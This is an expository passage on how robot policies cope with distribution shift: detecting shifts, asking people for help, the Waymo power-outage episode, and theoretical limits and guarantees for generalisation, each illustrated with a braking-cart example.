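In this example, the shift is a wet floor. After an alarm, the cart earns 0.76 on average if it ignores the alarm and brakes at 0.6 m, and 0.39 if it brakes at 1.2 m. Ignoring the alarm is better unless the penalty for a crash is more than about 2.3 points. If a person could check the floor, the average would rise to 0.90, so asking is worthwhile if the penalty for asking is less than 0.13. Without an alarm, the chance of a wet floor is about 1 in 1,900, and a check would raise the average by less than 0.001. The cart can therefore use the alarm to decide when to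 ask for a check, even though the alarm is too unreliable for choosing where to brake.

### From an alarm to an action

An alarm can correctly detect an unusual situation without showing how the robot should respond. On a wet floor, the cart should brake at a reading of 1.2 m. If the range finder reads 0.2 m too long, the cart should brake at a reading of 0.8 m. Both situations are unusual, but measuring their distance from the training data doesn't show which correction to make.

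*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026) found this gap in a simulated walking robot with a heavier torso. A simple distance measure detected over 95% of shifted samples with a 5% false-alarm rate, even at torso weights not used to calibrate it. But eight methods could barely distinguish known torso weights from new ones, because all the weights produced similar features in the network.

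Responding was much harder. Fine-tuning the whole controller lowered its return in normal conditions by 20 points in one set of tests and 50 in another. A single learned correction, applied everywhere, lowered it by 410. Zhao then left the controller unchanged and trained a separate small network for each known kind of shift:

action = original action + correction for this kind of shift

Each small network learned from comparisons between better and worse runs under its own shift. If the situation looked normal, the robot applied no correction. With these corrections, returns rose by 5 to 8 points for the heavier torsos and did not clearly change in normal conditions.

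That is a small gain. The returns started at about 26, and the same robot scored above 970 with doubled joint damping, a change that hardly affected it, so the corrected robot was still failing almost completely. The method also requires knowing the kinds of shift in advance and training under each one. With weakened motors, some runs went well and others badly for no consistent reason, and the correction lowered the average return from 65 to 48.

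*Learning What to Say to Your VLA* (2026) describes a similar asymmetry for robots that take written instructions. It is easier to predict that a different wording could improve performance than to find that wording. The method therefore changes the user's instruction only when a calibrated predictor forecasts an improvement.

### When to stop and when to ask

A robot that can't correct itself can stop, try again or hand over to a person. Podolinsky and colleagues also trained VLA-TuG to identify the likely type of failure, so that the response could match the danger. For example, a missed grasp may need only another try. In two demonstrations, the robot paused after an alarm, was nudged towards the right place and then succeeded. The researchers did not measure how often this works.

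Stopping helps only if the alarm comes early enough. If the cart detects the wet floor only when it skids, it has already started braking with 0.6 m left, and it needs 1.02 m to stop. A person could not respond to the alarm in time either.

When a robot can afford to wait, conformal prediction can also help it decide whether to ask. Ren and colleagues (2023) did this in *Robots That Ask For Help*, for robots whose plans come from a language model:

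1. The language model proposes several possible next steps and gives each a probability.
2. Beforehand, the designers collect scenarios with known correct answers and record how much probability the model gave to each.
3. They set a cut-off low enough to keep the correct step in, say, 90% of cases.
4. In use, the robot discards every option below the cut-off. If exactly one remains, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person.

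Suppose the cut-off is 0.25 and someone asks for "the cup" when two are on the table. If the model gives one cup 0.55 and the other 0.40, both are above the cut-off, so the robot asks which one is meant. If the model gives the first cup 0.95, the robot fetches it without asking. The robot asks more often when the model is unsure, and the designers can choose the error rate. But the 90% is an average over situations like those used for calibration. In an unfamiliar kitchen, the model may give 0.95 to the wrong cup, and the robot will fetch it without asking.

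### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reported that driverless Waymo taxis stopped mid-ride across the city, some in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

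According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars already had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car would sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time so many requests came at once that they formed a backlog, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and brought them back to their depots in waves.

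An example with invented numbers shows how such a system can fail, since Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests, the number of staff or the length of the delays. Suppose 1,000 cars each ask for help once every ten hours, and each answer takes a minute. Five people can answer 300 requests an hour, three times the normal load. If a power cut then makes 500 cars ask within a few minutes, the last one waits about 100 minutes. Staffing based on the average load works when cars run into trouble independently, but not when a shared cause makes many of them ask at once.

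The lights really were out, so false alarms were not the main difficulty, but many of the requests were probably unnecessary because the cars already had a suitable rule. Waymo responded by sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This reduces the need for help when help is scarcest, though it covers only a kind of shift that the company now knows about.

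Stopping was not a safe default either, because a car that waits in a junction blocks other traffic. According to a commentary from Stanford CIS, some robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. Clearing them could mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote helpers deal with each car separately.

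## What theory says can and cannot be guaranteed

A robot that can neither ask for help nor test its surroundings sometimes has to guess, and a short proof shows that no training method can remove the risk of guessing wrong. Most theorems about new environments avoid this problem by making assumptions, so their practical value depends on whether those assumptions hold.

### Two buildings with the same recordings

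Suppose the cart's recordings come from corridors that look and behave the same in buildings A and B. Each building also has a junction that no recorded cart reached. The unloading bay is to the left of the junction in A and to the right in B, and nothing in view shows which building the cart is in.

The two buildings produce identical training data, so any algorithm will train the same policy in both, or the same mixture of policies if training involves chance. Let p be the probability that the trained cart turns left. It goes wrong with probability

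1 − p in building A, and p in building B

The two error rates add up to 100%, so the larger is at least 50%. This holds for any network and any algorithm, and more recordings of the corridors don't change it. With ten possible turnings and ten buildings, the worst error rate is at least 90%.

If 90% of buildings are like A, always turning left is wrong in only 10% of buildings, but it is wrong in every building like B. A sign at the junction would help only if the cart had learned what such signs mean.

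If a wrong turn leads to a dead end and the cart can reverse, one trial is enough to find the right turn. A cart with memory then makes at most one mistake, however many runs follow. But if a wrong turn leads down a flight of stairs, the cart finds this out too late, and only information it has before turning can help, for example from a person or a map.

### What coverage means

Guarantees for offline training avoid the unrecorded junction by assuming coverage. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Zero-Shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure it through uncertainty. For a task with a finite list of states and actions, their formula reduces to

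Γ(s, a) = β / √(N(s, a) + 1)

where N(s, a) is how often the data include action a in state s at a given step, and β depends on the size of the task and the confidence required. An algorithm can subtract Γ from its value estimates, which is a form of pessimism. In a single environment, its return then falls short of the best policy's by at most

2 E[Γ(s₁, a₁) + … + Γ(s_H, a_H)]

with high probability. H is the number of steps, and the states and actions are those that the *best* policy would meet. The data can therefore leave out most bad actions, provided they include the good ones often enough. With 99 recordings of an action, Γ falls from β to β/10. At the junction N is 0 for both turns, so Γ stays at β and the bound allows complete failure.

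Wang and colleagues also use a stronger condition, which requires the data to cover the full range of states and actions. If φ is a list of d features that describes a state and action, the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ must be at least c/d at every step, for some positive constant c. When each state-action pair has its own feature, every pair must occur with probability at least c/d. Recordings of a skilled driver can meet only the weaker condition, because a skilled driver never makes most of the possible mistakes.

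Either condition applies only to the environment that produced the data, so good coverage of a dry floor guarantees nothing on a wet one.

### How similar environments must be

A guarantee for new environments has to assume some similarity between them. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, start from an older result called the Simulation Lemma. Suppose two environments' rewards differ by at most ξᵣ at any step, and their probabilities for the next state by at most ξₜ in total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If returns lie between 0 and 1, any policy's returns in the two environments differ by at most

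H(ξᵣ + ξₜ)

Runs in the two environments can follow the same path except for a chance of at most ξₜ per step that they separate. The proof adds up these chances, and separating changes the return by at most 1. Over 100 steps, a ξₜ of 0.0001 changes the return by at most 0.01. A ξₜ of 0.01 allows a change of 1, so the lemma rules out nothing. The lemma doesn't help with the cart, whose motion involves no chance. Even a slightly more slippery floor is certain to change its speed after braking, which counts as the maximum distance of 1.

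Malik and colleagues then also assumed that a single policy earns the best possible return from the usual starting state in every environment. They proved that even then, finding a policy that generalises can still take an exponential amount of practice, although each environment is easy to solve on its own and the learner can start from any state. With two actions and 50 steps there are about 10¹⁵ routes, and reward differences of around 1/H per step, where H is the number of steps, are enough to hide the one that works everywhere.

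Generalisation becomes tractable in their setting if one policy is close to the best from *every* state in every environment, and if actions have the same, fully predictable effects everywhere. To see why every state matters, suppose a cart chooses between an east and a west aisle, then between two bays. In the east aisle the same bay is open in every building, so going east and choosing that bay always works. In the west aisle the open bay varies. A method that estimates the best return still available in each building gives both aisles the same value, because each has an open bay. It may therefore choose west, where no fixed choice of bay works in every building. Requiring one policy to be close to the best from every state excludes aisles like the west one.

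Malik and colleagues say their positive result applies to a toy setting, and they think the true requirement lies somewhere between the two conditions. The cart on wet and dry floors meets neither condition unless it can observe friction.

### What pre-training can save

*On the Power of Pre-training for Generalization in RL* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2022) assumes that training and test environments come from the same distribution. It proves that in some families of environments, every policy that can't learn in the new environment falls short of the best policy for that environment by a fixed amount on average.

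Training can still find the policy with the best *average* return. The number of training environments needed to get within ε of it grows roughly as

log(number of meaningfully different policies) / ε²

as in ordinary supervised learning. But the best average policy may be a bad one to deploy, like the cart that crashes on every wet floor because most floors are dry.

When learning can continue in the new environment, Ye and colleagues measured the total regret over K episodes. They found a family of environments in which even exact knowledge of the distribution reduces long-run regret by at most a factor of 16. Pre-training supplies a fixed amount of information, so a learner without pre-training eventually catches up as it gains experience.

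Pre-training can reduce regret by much more when the number of episodes is limited. The PCE algorithm prepares a short list of policies and the return expected from each. In the new environment it runs the policy with the highest expected return and drops it if the results are too far from that figure. Its regret bound over K episodes grows roughly as √(CK), where C is the number of environments needed to cover all but 1/√K of the probability. Without pre-training, the usual bound grows as √(SAHK), for S states, A actions and H steps per episode. With 1,000 states, two actions, 20 steps and only two possible floors, the PCE bound is about 140 times smaller, ignoring constants and logarithms.

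However, an algorithm with low regret can still cause many accidents. Suppose the cart will make 10,000 runs on a wet floor, and its list contains braking at 0.6 m with an expected return of 0.91 and braking at 1.2 m with 0.82. PCE tries 0.6 m first. Its test allows for noisy rewards, so with Ye and colleagues' settings, it would drop this policy only after 41 crashes. The crashes would lose about 34 of a possible 8,200 points, which is an excellent result in terms of regret, but they might destroy the cart.

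For tasks in which large losses are unacceptable, Ye and colleagues advise training the policy in an environment close to the target, instead of training it in many varied environments and hoping that it will generalise.

### Offline data from several environments

Wang and colleagues bring the two problems together: the policy learns only from recordings, and it must work at once in environments that the recordings don't include. Their algorithm PERM estimates each candidate policy's return separately in each of n recorded environments, subtracts the uncertainty, and picks the policy with the highest average. Compared with the best average policy, its shortfall is at most

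7√(2 log(6M/δ) / n) + 2U

with probability 1 − δ. M measures how many meaningfully different policies there are, and U is the total uncertainty Γ along the best policy's path, averaged over the n environments. Extra recordings from the same environments can reduce U, but only more environments reduce the other term. This fits the Procgen results, where more data from the same levels made little difference.

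PERM requires a record of which environment each recording came from. Wang and colleagues show what can go wrong without it, using an example with two equally likely environments and three actions. The recorded behaviour was nearly optimal in each environment, so the data contain the upper action only in environment V and the lower one only in W. The middle action appears rarely, and only in V.

| Action | Reward in V | Reward in W | True average | Reward in the pooled data |
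|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Middle | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Lower | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

An offline method that pools the recordings avoids the middle action, which is the best one. Wang and colleagues connect this with the finding that cloning often generalised better than offline reinforcement learning. The example doesn't support that comparison, because a cloned policy would also choose the upper and lower actions and average about 0. The learner needs labels, but it also needs recordings of the middle action in W, and there are none.

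### Robust agents and causal models

A *causal model* describes which variables in an environment directly affect which others, and with what probabilities. Unlike a list of correlations, it can predict what happens when someone changes a variable from outside. Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that an agent must have learned such a model if it chooses well under a wide enough range of shifts. Here, "learned" means that someone could use the agent's choices under all those shifts to reconstruct the causal model of everything that influences the outcome. If the choices are slightly worse than optimal, the errors in the reconstruction are roughly proportional.

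The proof finds the point at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a planner sets the cart's braking point before each run, and the floor is wet with an unknown probability q. Braking at 1.2 m is better than braking at 0.6 m when the chance of a wet floor is above 42%. We then tell the planner that a cleaner will dry the floor with probability λ, which lowers the chance of a wet floor to q(1 − λ). If a perfect planner switches to 0.6 m when λ reaches 0.3, then q × 0.7 = 0.42, so q must be 0.6.

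Similar tests reveal the direction of causation. Suppose wet floors look darker, and the planner receives the floor's colour. A robust planner ignores the colour if told that someone has painted the floor dark, but brakes early if told that someone has hosed it. These choices show that water affects the colour and that the colour does not affect the grip. An Alignment Forum post, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, gives the general intuition that an agent must model an outcome's direct causes, then the causes of those, and so on, to control that outcome despite disturbances.

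This result also limits what training data can achieve. If dark floors are always slippery in the recordings, the data may fit two explanations, that water darkens the floor or that a dark coating makes it slippery. The right response to a freshly painted floor depends on which is true, so the two-building proof applies again. Causal confusion in imitation learning arises from the same ambiguity.

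The theorem assumes that the agent knows which shift has occurred. This strengthens the conclusion, because coping with unknown shifts is harder and requires at least as much knowledge. The theorem is limited, however, by requiring the agent to handle changes to every relevant variable, including random mixtures of changes, which is far more than the seven kinds of change in LIBERO-Plus. Richens and Everitt expect agents that are robust to fewer shifts to have learned less complete models.

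Their proof also assumes that the agent's decision doesn't alter the surroundings that determine the outcome, so it doesn't cover most robots. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) removes this restriction.

### Agents that can reach many goals

A related theorem concerns new goals in a single environment. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an estimate of the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a). They consider an agent that accepts goals with up to n stages and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. Its choices alone are enough to calculate each transition probability P with an error of at most

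√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With P = 0.9, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.045.

The calculation uses either-or goals. Suppose a cart's wheel catches on a floor joint with unknown probability P at each crossing. Before making 100 crossings, the agent must commit to one of two outcomes, at most r catches or more than r. A perfect agent chooses "more than r" when r is small and "at most r" when r is large, switching near r = 100P. If it switches at 70, P is about 0.7. An agent that optimises only the next step needs no model of these probabilities, because it only has to know which action is most likely to succeed, not how likely.

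In an experiment with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered fairly accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, provided the agents did well on average at long ones. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theory to agents that act partly at random and can't observe everything. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) also covers such agents, and replaces the performance requirement on every goal with one on average performance.

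Nayebi treats each prediction as a bet. If one side wins 80% of the time, an agent that picks the wrong side in a tenth of its bets loses 7.5% of the best possible success rate. An agent that performs well on average must therefore make few wrong bets, except where the odds are nearly even and a wrong bet barely lowers the success rate. When the agent can't observe everything, it also needs memory that separates histories with different likely futures, such as a long skid and a short one, but only if its tasks depend on the difference.

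An agent with a single goal may need much less information about its environment. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) shows that in an environment with S states and A actions, an optimal policy for one reward contains S log₂ A bits of information about the environment. With 1,000 states and two actions, that is 1,000 bits, or one bit per state.

These theorems show what information an agent's choices contain, but not that a network stores the information as a separate model or plans with it. The models can also miss rare events. For a transition with a probability of 0.001, the error bound in the earlier example is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability, so an agent could meet the standard even if its choices contained almost no information about a rare crash. The 2025 theorem also assumes that every state is reachable from every other,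 so it doesn't cover irreversible failures such as the fall down the stairs.

The world model describes only the environment in which the agent is competent. A cart that can reach any goal on a dry floor may have no information about wet ones. Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals. Transition probabilities describe how the present leads to the future, but they generally don't show which of two variables that change together affects the other. An agent can plan for new goals without knowing this, but may need to know it when someone intervenes on one of the variables.

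### Why large pre-trained policies can still succeed

The negative results show that there is some family of environments on which every algorithm fails, but real homes need not be such a family. A grasp that works on a cup in one kitchen usually works in the next, because cups and gravity are much the same everywhere. This is close to Malik and colleagues' stronger condition, in which the same policy is good from every state in every environment. If a few policies together suit most homes, C in Ye and colleagues' bound is also small. Written instructions can also supply information, such as which way to turn at the junction.

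The positive results are cautious in their own way, because they have to cover every environment that satisfies their assumptions. Wang and colleagues' second algorithm, PPPO, has a guarantee that requires at least

400 H² log A / ε²

environments. For a task with ten steps, two actions and a maximum return of 10, keeping the average loss below 1 takes about 28,000 environments, as well as good coverage in each. Yet about 104 training homes were enough to make unfamiliar homes only slightly harder for π₀.₅. The formula makes no use of the similarity between homes, which probably explains much of the difference.

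How much structure real environments share is hard to measure, so the theorems explain such successes better than they predict them. Environments can also share more structure for one part of a task than for another. Two kitchens may share almost everything that matters for picking up a cup, but have floors on which a robot must start braking at different points. Success with cups in a hundred kitchens would then give no assurance that the robot could stop in time on a wet floor in the next one.
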